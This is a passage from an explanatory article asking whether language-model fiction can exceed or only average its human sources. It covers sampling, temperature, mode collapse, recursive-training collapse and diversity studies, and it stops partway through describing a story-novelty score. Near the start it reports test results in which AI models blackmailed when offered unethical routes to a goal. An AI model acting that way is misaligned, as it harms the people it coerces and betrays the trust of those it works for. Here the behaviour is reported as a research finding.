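# Can model-generated fiction exceed its human sources, or only average them?

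## What "average" and "exceed" mean for generated fiction

A large language model generates text using probabilities learned from a very large collection of human writing, including fiction. People disagree about what its stories can add to the ones it learned from. Some see generated fiction as a lossy copy that keeps what many authors share and drops rare perspectives and unusual moral cases. Others argue that chance, a well-chosen instruction and recombination (joining elements from different sources into a combination that none of them contains) can produce moral situations found in no human story. Both views depend on what "average" and "exceed" mean. Each word has several meanings, and a generator can be average in one respect but not in another.

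The dispute matters in practice because AI developers have begun to use generated stories to teach their models values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers had a model write stories about AI systems that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They trained a second model on about 14 million tokens of these stories (a token is a word or part of one), then on ordinary chat transcripts. In tests that offered an unethical route to a goal, this model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without the stories. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%.

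The stories did not target blackmail, so at least some of the lesson carried over to situations outside them. Anyone who teaches values through fiction still has reason to care about its range, because a model arguably needs examples most in moral tail cases. These are situations, perspectives or judgements that appear in very few human stories and that common moral rules handle badly.

### How a language model writes a story

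Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands of them. After "She opened the", the token "door" might get 30%, "letter" 8% and "sarcophagus" a minute fraction of 1%. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until it draws a special token that marks the end. This drawing is called sampling. The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

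p(story) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

During training, an algorithm goes through a collection of text, the corpus, and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next. A model with only this training is called a base model. Aboulalaâ explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) that a base model's target is the distribution of a passage drawn at random from everything people write in the language. A passage with high probability is therefore typical, but not necessarily true or good.

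A language model can produce sentences that are not in its corpus because it represents similar contexts in similar ways, so what it learns from one context also shapes its predictions in contexts it has never encountered. A table of corpus frequencies could only replay the corpus, since it would give every new sentence a probability of zero. Aboulalaâ gives this ability to generalize as the main reason for fitting a model when the corpus frequencies are already known. Language models therefore normally produce unseen text, but it is much harder to determine whether any of that text is new in a way that matters to a reader.

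The prompt, the text a user supplies, is one of two things that steer the sampling. The model continues the prompt by sampling from the distribution of texts that begin with those words. Asking for a story told by a country doctor in 1890 gives a different distribution from asking only for a story, so "the average story" always means the average given some prompt.

The other is temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) give the formula in *Large Language Models*. The model computes a score for each token, divides the scores by the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Below 1, the probable tokens become more likely and the rest less likely. As the temperature approaches 0, the program always takes the most probable token, which is called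 greedy decoding. Above 1, rare tokens become more likely.

Most people never use a base model, because companies first turn it into an assistant through post-training. In outline, they continue training it on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward function that approximates human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The resulting probabilities are something like those of human writing reweighted by what raters liked, so they no longer estimate how people write. Even the base model's sources are a selection, because developers filter the corpus before training. Baptista and colleagues list outliers among the things developers remove.

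### Three kinds of average

Suppose 100 authors each finish the same story, in which a nurse finds out that her brother has been stealing medicine from the hospital for patients who cannot pay. In 60 of the stories she reports him (ending A), in 30 she keeps quiet (ending B), and in 10 she says she stole the medicine herself (ending C). If we train a base model on these stories, the claim that its fiction will be "the average of its authors" could mean three things.

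It could mean the mixture, the probability distribution one gets by pooling what all the authors would write, each weighted by how much they contributed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, a study of models that imitate many experts, write it for equal weights as

mixture(story) = (1/k) × [p₁(story) + p₂(story) + … + pₖ(story)]

where k is the number of authors and pᵢ is the distribution of stories that author i would write. A model that fits its training data perfectly reproduces exactly this. What it averages is probabilities, and the stories themselves stay distinct. A draw from the mixture gives A, B or C, in the proportions 60, 30 and 10, and never a compromise between them. In this sense the average contains every rare voice in the data at its original strength. The strength may be slight, of course, and an author who contributes ten times as much text as another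 counts ten times as much.

"Average" could also mean the mode, the single most probable output. Among the three endings, this is A. For whole texts, even the most probable output can be very unlikely. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable long sequence of flips is all heads, yet hardly anyone would expect to see it. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar example, with 20 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. All heads comes up about 0.08% of the time, while the sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads together account for over 53%. Each of those sequences is less probable than all heads, but there are a great many of them. Word-by-word sampling likewise almost never produces the most probable text. So the claim that a language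 model writes the most probable story is false of the exact wording under ordinary sampling. It can still be close to true of the plot, where there are few options and one of them may hold most of the probability.

The remaining sense is a blend, a story that combines ordinary features from across the group in a way that no author did. Suppose a story has ten features (setting, narrator, season, ending and so on), that 60% of authors make the most common choice for each, and that the choices are independent. Then about 0.6% of authors (0.6¹⁰) make the most common choice for all ten, so more likely than not, none of the 100 authors has written this most conventional story. Matching nothing in the corpus is therefore, alone, weak evidence that a generated story is original.

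Published findings do not always fit a single sense. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum in answer to the same 44 prompts. Judges saw a reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. When the reference was human and the candidates were one human story and one model story, human judges picked the model's story 73% of the time, though there were only 11 such triplets. In a larger automated comparison with four leading models, the human candidate was chosen 6.8% of the time, counting only the judgements that the automated judge marked as most confident. D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models converge on a "mean" narrative, producing stories that resemble individual human stories but lack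 their diversity as a group.

A generator stuck on the mode would produce the same pattern as the blend their "mean" suggests. In the example, two different authors chosen at random agree on the ending about 45% of the time, while a generator that always writes A agrees with a random author 60% of the time. It is closer to the typical human than humans are to one another because it has dropped the variety. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the mode from a blend. It is evidence against the mixture, at least for these models and prompts, because a generator that sampled faithfully from the mixture would resemble a given author no more often than another author does.

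### What temperature does to the rare ending

If temperature acted directly on the three endings, we could calculate its effect by raising each share to the power 1/temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, this would square the shares, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.46, gives 78%, 20% and 2%.

| Temperature | A: she reports him | B: she keeps quiet | C: she takes the blame |
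|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The loss is greatest for the tail, the outputs that are individually rare. Temperature 0.5 makes C between four and five times rarer, but an ending that one author in a thousand would choose becomes 460 times rarer, appearing in roughly one story in 460,000. A setting that seems to favor common outputs only mildly can in effect eliminate a moral tail case.

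The 2% figure is approximate because the arithmetic applies temperature to whole endings, while in practice temperature acts on each next token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. Applying temperature token by token favours an opening that leads to many moderately probable continuations over one that leads to a single highly probable continuation. In the nurse's story, C's share at temperature 0.5 is about 3% if B and C start with the same word, and about 1% if A and B do. The direction of the effect is the same in both cases. Greedy decoding can even miss the most probable text if that text begins with a less probable word.

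Post-training creates a larger gap between the example and practice. The table assumes that the model starts from the authors' shares of 60, 30 and 10, but a post-trained assistant may not. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest real-life equivalent of the example. It uses 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, with verdicts from an average of about 32 commenters per dilemma. The researchers put each dilemma to ten language models as many times as there were human verdicts, then compared how often the models and the commenters found the behaviour acceptable. At temperature 1, where a faithful copy of the commenters would have split as they did, the best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average. Where the commenters divided almost evenly, GPT models were off by about 34 points, and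 even the best performers frequently settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

The reasons behind the verdicts followed a similar pattern. Nine of the ten values that people invoked most often were also among the models' top ten, but the top ten made up 81.6% of all the values in the models' reasons and only 35.2% in the human ones. The models' reasons therefore featured roughly the right common values but had far too little variety. These are verdicts on real quarrels by one online community, and fiction might behave differently, but they suggest that setting the temperature to 1 is not enough to recover the human mixture.

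Changing the temperature does not always have much effect. When D K and Hatzel tested temperatures between 0.2 and 1 on several versions of one small model, only the version that had not yet gone through preference training became appreciably more varied at higher temperatures. Mode collapse means that a model concentrates its outputs on a few possibilities, as a generator that always wrote A would. Model collapse is a different problem, in which successive models degrade as each learns from the output of the one before.

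### Three ways to exceed

"Exceed" can also mean several things. A generator might write a single story better than any its source authors would write. Its stories might have wider coverage, meaning that they include more of the range of human stories than the sources do. Or it might produce a situation or an insight that is in none of the sources.

Success in one of these does not guarantee success in the others. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction for generated data of any kind, measuring three independent qualities: fidelity (each sample looks real), diversity (the samples cover the variety of the real data) and generalisation (the samples are not copies). For example, a program that generates pictures of cats may produce too many orange tabbies and no calicos, even if every picture is convincing. A program that copies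 its training data scores perfectly on fidelity and diversity but creates nothing new. These measures apply only loosely to fiction. The scores are highest when the generated distribution equals the real one, so they cannot show that a generator has done better than its sources, and a fine story may be good because it is untypical.

Suppose each of the 100 authors has a weakness of their own, such as a muddled timeline or wooden dialogue, and the generator that always writes A avoids nearly all of these by following what most authors do at each point. Its one story might then be better than every story it learned from. But its coverage is very poor, because it leaves out the choices of 40 authors, and every moral idea in its story had already occurred to the other 60.

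At temperature 1, by contrast, all three endings appear in the same proportions as among the authors, given enough stories. A batch of 20 lacks C about 12% of the time, compared with 64% at temperature 0.5. But the generated stories are on average only as good as the authors' stories, and that average cannot be higher than the best of them. At temperature 2, C appears twice as often as it did among the authors, so the endings are more evenly spread than in the sources. They are still the same three endings, though, and the prose may suffer because the higher temperature makes improbable words more likely everywhere, not only at the moral turning point.

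A different generator might always write another ending, D, in which the nurse persuades the hospital to open a fund for patients who cannot pay. None of the 100 authors thought of this ending. The generator exceeds its sources in novelty, but it produces none of their endings and may write badly. D's value as a moral idea is also uncertain, because it resolves an old conflict in a new way rather than introducing a new kind of conflict.

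In each of the three senses, it also matters whether the generator must exceed each contributor or all of them together, which is much harder. In coverage, a generator can easily exceed each of the 100 authors by producing two endings, since each author wrote only one. To exceed all 100 together, it must include an ending that none of them wrote. That ending need not be new to humanity, because a corpus is only a sample of what people write, and some author outside it may have published D years ago.

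For quality, Zhang and colleagues use the easier standard, under which a model transcends its sources when its average score on a task is higher than that of the best single contributor. They add that the effect they studied, in which individual errors cancel out, is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. A harder standard would compare the model with what the 100 authors could write together by reading one another's drafts, borrowing the best dialogue and cutting the weak scenes. A story that is better than every individual submission might still be worse than this joint work.

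The same difficulty is harder to settle for insight. Perhaps no single author observes that the nurse who keeps quiet and the nurse who takes the blame both protect the hospital from having to change its prices, but a careful reader of all 100 stories could work it out. A model that put this observation into a story would go beyond each of its sources while using only what they supply together.

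## The argument that generated stories lose rare cases

The case for calling generated fiction a lossy copy comes down to four claims:

1. A language model is a finite summary of the texts it learned from.
2. Finite summaries lose rare items before common ones.
3. Moral insight lies disproportionately in rare items.
4. Training new models on generated stories compounds the loss.

Losing rare cases would make generated stories narrower than their sources. In moral fiction, this is a serious fault only if the rare cases contain much of the insight, and the loss gets worse over time only if new models are trained on the generated stories.

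### Chiang's photocopier and his ten thousand choices

Two essays by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang are the best-known statements of the argument, though he makes only part of it. His *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) opens with a photocopier error from 2013. Workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy gave all three as 14.13. The machine saved space by storing a single image for regions it classed as similar, including the three area labels. Engineers call compression lossy when it permanently discards information, as the JPEG format does with photographs.

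Chiang then imagines compressing the whole Web to 1% of its size by storing statistical regularities instead of words, and argues that ChatGPT is much like the result. Lossy compression programs often fill gaps by interpolation, such as restoring a missing pixel by averaging the pixels around it. In Chiang's view, ChatGPT does the same with text when a user asks it to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence.

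For fiction, the photocopier is a more worrying comparison than the blur in the title. The copied floor plan was sharp, so nobody could detect the error without the original. A rare moral case could disappear in the same way if a model turned the story of a nurse who takes the blame for her brother into a well-written story of a nurse who reports him.

Chiang also makes a concession in the essay that weakens the argument. The most compact way to store a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator, which can then do sums that were never in the file. So a summary that captures the rule behind its examples can regenerate items it did not store. Chiang thought that GPT-3, the model ChatGPT was built from, had not worked out the rules of arithmetic, because it got only 10% of sums with five-digit numbers right. Later models no longer have that trouble. But it is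 less clear that a model could regenerate moral tail cases from a rule, since common moral rules handle them badly by definition.

Chiang proposed testing his analogy by asking whether a company would train a new model on text generated by its current one. If models began to produce output as good as their input, he wrote, the analogy would no longer apply. Anthropic's experiment with stories about well-behaved AI systems passes the first part of this test, but it does not show that the stories were as good as human ones in every respect. A set of stories can serve a narrow purpose well and still leave out most of what people write.

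In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), Chiang estimates that a ten-thousand-word story requires something like ten thousand choices, and that a hundred-word prompt supplies about a hundred of them. The program has to fill in the rest. If it averages other writers' choices, he argues, it makes the least interesting choices possible, and if it imitates one writer, the story is derivative.

"Average" cannot refer to the mixture here, because the mixture keeps writers' odd choices intact. Chiang's complaint fits a program that always picks the most popular option. It may still describe today's assistants well, since D K and Hatzel found that the assistants' stories converged on a generic narrative, but that finding is about particular models and does not follow from learning by prediction.

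Chiang cares that a person is communicating something, not that what they say is rare. In the same essay, he points out that a sincere apology means something even though countless people have used the same words, and that a work of art need not be unlike every earlier one. His essays therefore support the claims about summaries and averages, but the claim about rare moral insight needs support from elsewhere. In an interview published by Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he still found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work.

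### Why rare stories might hold more moral insight

Researchers saw fiction as a possible source of values for machines well before ChatGPT. *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016) observes that although societies have no user manual, their collected fiction encodes values that people rarely state. A machine that understood stories could learn these values, a process the paper calls machine enculturation.

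The argument that rare cases matter draws on narrative ethics, a field associated with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) takes from this field the idea that fiction can present dilemmas too specific and too tied to emotion for abstract principles to capture. The paper adds that a model can often answer an invented test dilemma by recognizing its type and applying the usual framework, but that this does not work for published fiction whose dilemmas have no resolution. If that is right, the stories that teach the most are those that fit no familiar type.

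Another argument concerns fairness. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) note in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that improbable events often concern marginalized groups. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) similarly points out that minority dialects and marginalized viewpoints are often already improbable in the data, so anything that makes rare cases rarer harms them most.

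These are good reasons to think that some rare stories matter a great deal. They do not show that insight is concentrated in rare stories generally, because many are rare only because their plot is muddled or their setting is unusual. Enculturation also depends heavily on common stories. The 2016 paper treats characters' actions as demonstrations of socially appropriate behaviour, and anything a society considers appropriate should appear in many of its stories. A model that lost the rare stories might still learn ordinary decency and do badly only where that gives no clear answer.

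### Do finite summaries lose rare items first?

A rare kind of story can drop out at several points. It may never enter the corpus, the model may learn it badly, or a batch of generated stories may happen not to include it. The first and last of these are matters of simple probability. If a type of story has frequency p, the chance that n independently drawn stories contain no example of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

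A batch of 10,000 stories has about a 37% chance of containing no example of a type of story that turns up once in 10,000. That chance falls to 5% with about 30,000 stories and to 1% with about 46,000. If 1,000 different types are each this rare, together they make up a tenth of all stories, but a batch of 10,000 will lack about 370 of them.

Ten thousand stories drawn at random from human authors would lack just as many types, because the calculation doesn't depend on who or what wrote them. It is therefore an argument against small collections, and a model at least makes it easy to generate more stories.

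What the model itself loses depends on how it learns. During training, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the algorithm tries to reduce the average penalty over the corpus. A type found in one story in 10,000 contributes only about one ten-thousandth of that average. Small improvements on common stories therefore reduce the average more when a model has limited capacity, which supports the claim that rare items are lost first. But the penalty grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so training strongly discourages the model from treating anything in its corpus as nearly impossible. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs and Literature* reasonably concludes that a model trained only on prediction should learn to do common things often and rare things rarely. The commenter attributes the shift towards the most common choices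 to later training, as does *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of how post-training reduces variety in fiction.

A summary that is too simple can also add things that its sources lack. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The curve is wrong even with unlimited data, and if the peaks are far apart, it is highest between them, where there is hardly any data. The equivalent in fiction would be a kind of story that no author has written, a compromise between two existing kinds. A model with finite capacity can therefore produce stories outside the range of its sources, but these additions are errors and would be insightful only by luck.

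The clearest evidence that small models lose rare cases comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, reports that such students often fail on rarely mentioned facts, though this evidence concerns knowledge rather than stories. Together, the theory and the evidence support the claim that models tend to lose rare items. How strong this tendency is depends on the model's size and on what is done to it after it learns to predict text.

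### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has an exact version of the idea that a copy cannot contain more than the original. Let X be what people have written, Y a model trained on it, and Z a set of stories that the model generates. If Z depends on X only through Y, the data-processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose a scholar wants to know what percentage of authors would let the nurse take the blame. If training has blurred the difference between 10% and 8%, the scholar can't recover it by generating more stories.

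*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) applies the same reasoning to repeated training. Synthetic data derived entirely from one fixed batch of real data cannot hold more information than that batch. The paper compares this to bootstrapping, a statistical method that draws repeatedly from the same data. Bootstrapping helps estimate uncertainty, but it cannot create new observations.

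The inequality is a theorem, so only its implications can be disputed. It limits what generated stories can reveal about human writing, but not how good or surprising they can be. Chance alone can produce a story that nobody has written, and a reader may learn from it even though it gives the scholar no new evidence about authors. Similarly, a mathematical proof adds no information, in this sense, to its axioms, yet people learn a great deal from proofs. The observation about the hospital's prices is similar, because it follows from the 100 nurse stories taken together.

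The inequality also assumes that human writing reaches the generated stories only through the model. This is false in ordinary use, because people add information when they write prompts and when they choose among outputs. Choosing one of N candidates can add up to log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In his second essay, Chiang describes how the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at the 20 in an exhibition. Keeping one image in 5,000 can add up to about 12 bits, on top of the information in his detailed prompts. Chiang grants that someone who works this way can deserve to be called an artist, but he doubts that companies want to build tools that demand so much effort.

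*Technohybridism* (2026) describes a similar difference at the scale of a society. In a closed training loop, a model's output goes straight back into training, whereas in a community, people and institutions first select which machine-written text will persist. Outside feedback, such as a program that checks answers, also adds information, and in some tasks it can help a model outperform the people it imitates.

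Selection, however, adds information about the selector. Miller's 12 bits reflect his taste. An editor who looks for moral cases that the usual rules handle badly could assemble a collection of generated stories with a larger share of such cases than the corpus had. Choosing familiar stories also adds information, but it makes the collection narrower.

### How repeated training removes a rare story

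The claim that losses compound is about model collapse, in which each model learns from the previous model's output. In the simplest version, each model is a table of how often each type of story occurs. The first model exactly matches the frequencies in 10,000 stories, one of which is of a rare type. Sampling from it at temperature 1 produces 10,000 new stories, which replace the old ones as the training data for the next model, and the process repeats.

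On average, the second set also contains one story of the rare type. It has a 37% chance of containing none, 37% of containing one, 18% of containing two, and 8% of containing three or more. Gains and losses balance in every round, so the expected share stays at one in 10,000. But a model trained on a set with no examples gives the type zero probability, so the type can never come back. A set with two examples can still fall to one or none in the next round.

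In the long run, chance removes every type but one. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives the probabilities. A type that starts with a share of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of disappearing and a 0.01% chance of becoming the only type left. Its average share can therefore stay constant even though it almost always disappears.

How long this takes depends on how many examples there were at the start. Suresh and colleagues prove that a type with c examples in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−c/k). A sharper version of their formula gives these approximate chances that a type has disappeared from the 10,000 stories:

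| Examples at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | 14% |

The time it takes to lose a type is roughly proportional to the number of examples of it. A type with 100 examples has an even chance of being gone after about 290 rounds. Suresh and colleagues conclude that fairly frequent words and phrases are forgotten slowly. Moral tail cases have few examples by definition, so the same formula implies that they would be lost much sooner.

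Total collapse to a single type takes far longer still. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) gives the expected number of rounds as proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of how evenly the types are spread. For 10,000 stories split equally between two endings, that is about 14,000 rounds. The paper argues that total collapse, taken at face value, poses virtually no threat at present, and it treats how fast the tail disappears as a separate question. A collection can still appear varied for thousands of rounds after it has lost nearly all its rarest cases.

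Generating more stories in each round helps preserve rare types. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat repeated training as a random walk in which larger samples mean smaller steps. They show that the dataset has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to keep the accumulated error bounded, and faster still if the estimation method is biased. In the story example, making each new set twice as large as the last would cut the chance of ever losing a type that began with one example from near certainty to about 20%. After ten doublings, though, each set would contain more than ten million stories.

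Low temperature causes a different kind of loss, which would happen even if every set of stories were infinitely large. At temperature 0.5, the ending in which the nurse takes the blame drops from 10% to 2% in the first round, as in the earlier table. It falls to 0.07% in the second and to less than one story in a million in the third. Even a temperature of 0.9 reduces the same ending from 10% to about 0.5% in ten rounds.

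Unlike the table of frequencies, real language models give every possible token at least a minute probability, so no story's probability ever reaches exactly zero. A model that has lost every example of a rare type might still produce it by generalizing from related stories, or the probability might be so small that nobody would ever see the result. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these happens, so there is reason to look at experiments.

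### From the 2024 experiment to keeping the old data

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a paper in *Nature*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. Given each block of 64 tokens, the model then generated the next 64, producing an artificial collection as large as the real one. The researchers trained a second model on this collection and repeated the process for nine generations.

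Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing among, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original data, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. In one example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

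The models increasingly produced text to which the first model already assigned high probability, so the tail of the original distribution shrank. They also developed a new tail of sequences that the first model would never have produced, which Shumailov and colleagues interpret as accumulated errors. A measure of novelty alone would have counted some of these errors as successes.

The method of generation limits what this experiment shows about chance. The researchers used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at every step. Like a low temperature, beam search favours probable text by design. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when models sample at temperature 1.

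The assumption that new data replace the old drew more criticism. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared adding new data to the old with replacing the old. For their test on text, they trained models with between 9 million and 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on TinyStories, a collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each model generated a collection as large as the original, and the next model was trained from scratch either on that new collection alone or on the original and all the generated collections so far.

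When the new stories replaced the old, the average penalty on test stories rose with each round, and faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1. By the eighth round, the largest model was writing words such as "possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones instead, the penalty stayed level or fell. Having more data explains only part of this difference, because models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic collections still got worse, though more slowly.

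A simple statistical model in the same paper explains the difference. When data are replaced, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, round i adds an amount proportional to 1/i², because the newest stories make up a smaller and smaller share of the data. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

This is strong evidence against the idea that training on generated text must ruin a model, but weaker evidence about rare stories. The test penalty is an average, and losing a type that makes up one story in 10,000 would hardly change it. In a separate experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues with pictures of faces, even models trained on accumulated data no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories, though they still varied major features such as gender.

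A further limitation is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the experiment's "original" data. The later models stayed faithful to these simple children's stories, but the test could not detect whatever GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already left out of human storytelling.

The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. Shumailov and colleagues count the loss of rare cases as early model collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for a marked worsening of average error. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of the term. Both groups can be right, because a model can lose rare cases while keeping a low average error.

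### Rare cores, narrow selectors and fresh data

*SynthSentry* (2026), which develops a method for detecting synthetic data, cites theoretical work in which collapse cuts off the tail of the distribution instead of thinning it evenly. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) reports that repeated self-training amplifies surface features of text while complex sentence structure disappears. Text can therefore become more mannered and less varied at the same time.

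Counting how often a rare category appears can also mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, studied small pictures of clothes and accessories. Each new model trained on fresh real pictures and on pictures from the previous model, some of which the researchers had randomly altered. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The alterations had caused the classifier to label ordinary items as bags and had made the bags themselves less typical.

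Something similar could happen in fiction, although we can't infer a rate for stories from an experiment with clothes. The number of stories about whistleblowers might stay the same while adventure stories that happen to include a whistleblower replace those that explore divided loyalty. A checklist of moral themes would not reveal the change. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals that people and models draw from stories, makes the related point that the lessons readers take away do not fit neatly into fixed lists of moral categories.

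Selection, the remedy many developers favour, can cause the same kind of loss. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analyse a process that keeps all earlier data and adds only the generated samples closest to a preferred target. In their mathematical model, accumulation without selection preserves about 99% of the original variance indefinitely when each round has 200 samples. With selection, the variance shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly.

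The original data stay in the collection during this process but make up a smaller and smaller part of it, while everything new resembles the target. The loss is hard to notice because each selected item may look excellent by the selector's standard. A story editor, a panel of raters or a written description of good character could serve as the target. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments by judging samples against a reference pooled from several sources with different gaps. *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise reports that models are more fragile when their synthetic data come from few sources.

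Fresh human data have a different effect, because they can restore what has disappeared. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, considers a process in which a fraction a of each round's data comes from the original source. The expected distribution then follows

next average = a × original + (1 − a) × current average

so any gap between the average and the original shrinks by the fraction a in every round. If a is zero, the process ends in total collapse. If a is above zero, however small, the long-run average equals the original distribution.

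This is less reassuring for rare moral cases than it sounds. If 1% of each set of 10,000 stories is new human writing, a type of story with a frequency of one in 10,000 enters from that writing only about once in 100 rounds. Each time it does, it has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round. Its long-run average is correct only because long absences alternate with periods when it is too common. Borkar argues more generally that the samples become noisier even though their average is right, and calls this degeneration to distinguish it from collapse.

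Both the proportion of human data and its weight in training therefore matter. In a study of the accuracy of statistical estimates, He and colleagues show that mixing real and synthetic data without weights is always worse than using the best weighting. When each round contains equal amounts of both, the best weight for the real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. With suitable weights, adding synthetic data can produce more accurate estimates than training on the current round's real data alone. A developer who cared most about rare stories would have reason to select rare human stories deliberately instead of relying on chance to include them.

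### What one generation of stories can lose

Most of this research concerns repeated training, and it does not show that a single set of stories from a model trained on human text has collapsed. In the simple version, sampling once at temperature 1 does not change the expected share of any type. A batch of 10,000 may lack a one-in-10,000 case, but a second batch from the same model may include it, because the model still assigns it the right probability. The loss becomes permanent only when someone discards the model and its sources and trains a successor on the first batch.

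Even a model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model that never sees real data does not collapse if its only teacher has stable sources of data. Collapse spreads from models that no longer learn from any stable source. Training one model on the stories of another, as Anthropic did, is much closer to the stable case than to training nine generations of models, each on the output of the one before.

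"Does not collapse" means here that errors stop growing, but there can still be a sizeable loss at the first step. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw this when they trained models to generate the shapes of molecules. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, performance became significantly worse in the first round and hardly changed afterwards. For stories, the danger at that first step comes mostly from the model's bias, not from chance. If a post-trained assistant gives the nurse who takes the blame a probability of 2% where human authors gave her 10%, a student model that learns only from the assistant's stories will start from 2%, however many it trains on.

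## What generated stories leave out

A post-trained assistant might leave out rare kinds of story even before anyone trains a second model on its output. Researchers test this by giving people and models the same starting point and comparing what they write. Most of these comparisons find that the generated stories are less varied. It is harder to establish how much less, because each method misses some kinds of variation, and few of the studies look directly at moral content.

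### Plots that come back

In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns abruptly away. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from the man's question. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman said to take the second left, in 18 he said the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark. Each continuation is plausible alone, and a reader would notice the repetition only after reading many of them.

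The researchers turned this observation into a measure called the Sui Generis score, after the Latin for "of its own kind". They cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each cut, a model received the story so far and wrote 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained an event like the one in a given later segment, ignoring details such as names. The share that did is the segment's echo rate after that cut, and the score is

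score of segment i = weighted average, over all earlier cuts j, of −log(echo rate of i after cut j)

Cuts near the beginning get more weight, so a segment scores lowest if the model produces something like it from just the first few lines. An echo in one of 20 continuations gives a score of 3.00. In a published example, segments with no echo score 13.82, the value for a rate of one in a million. A story's average therefore depends heavily on how many of its events never recur in the continuations.

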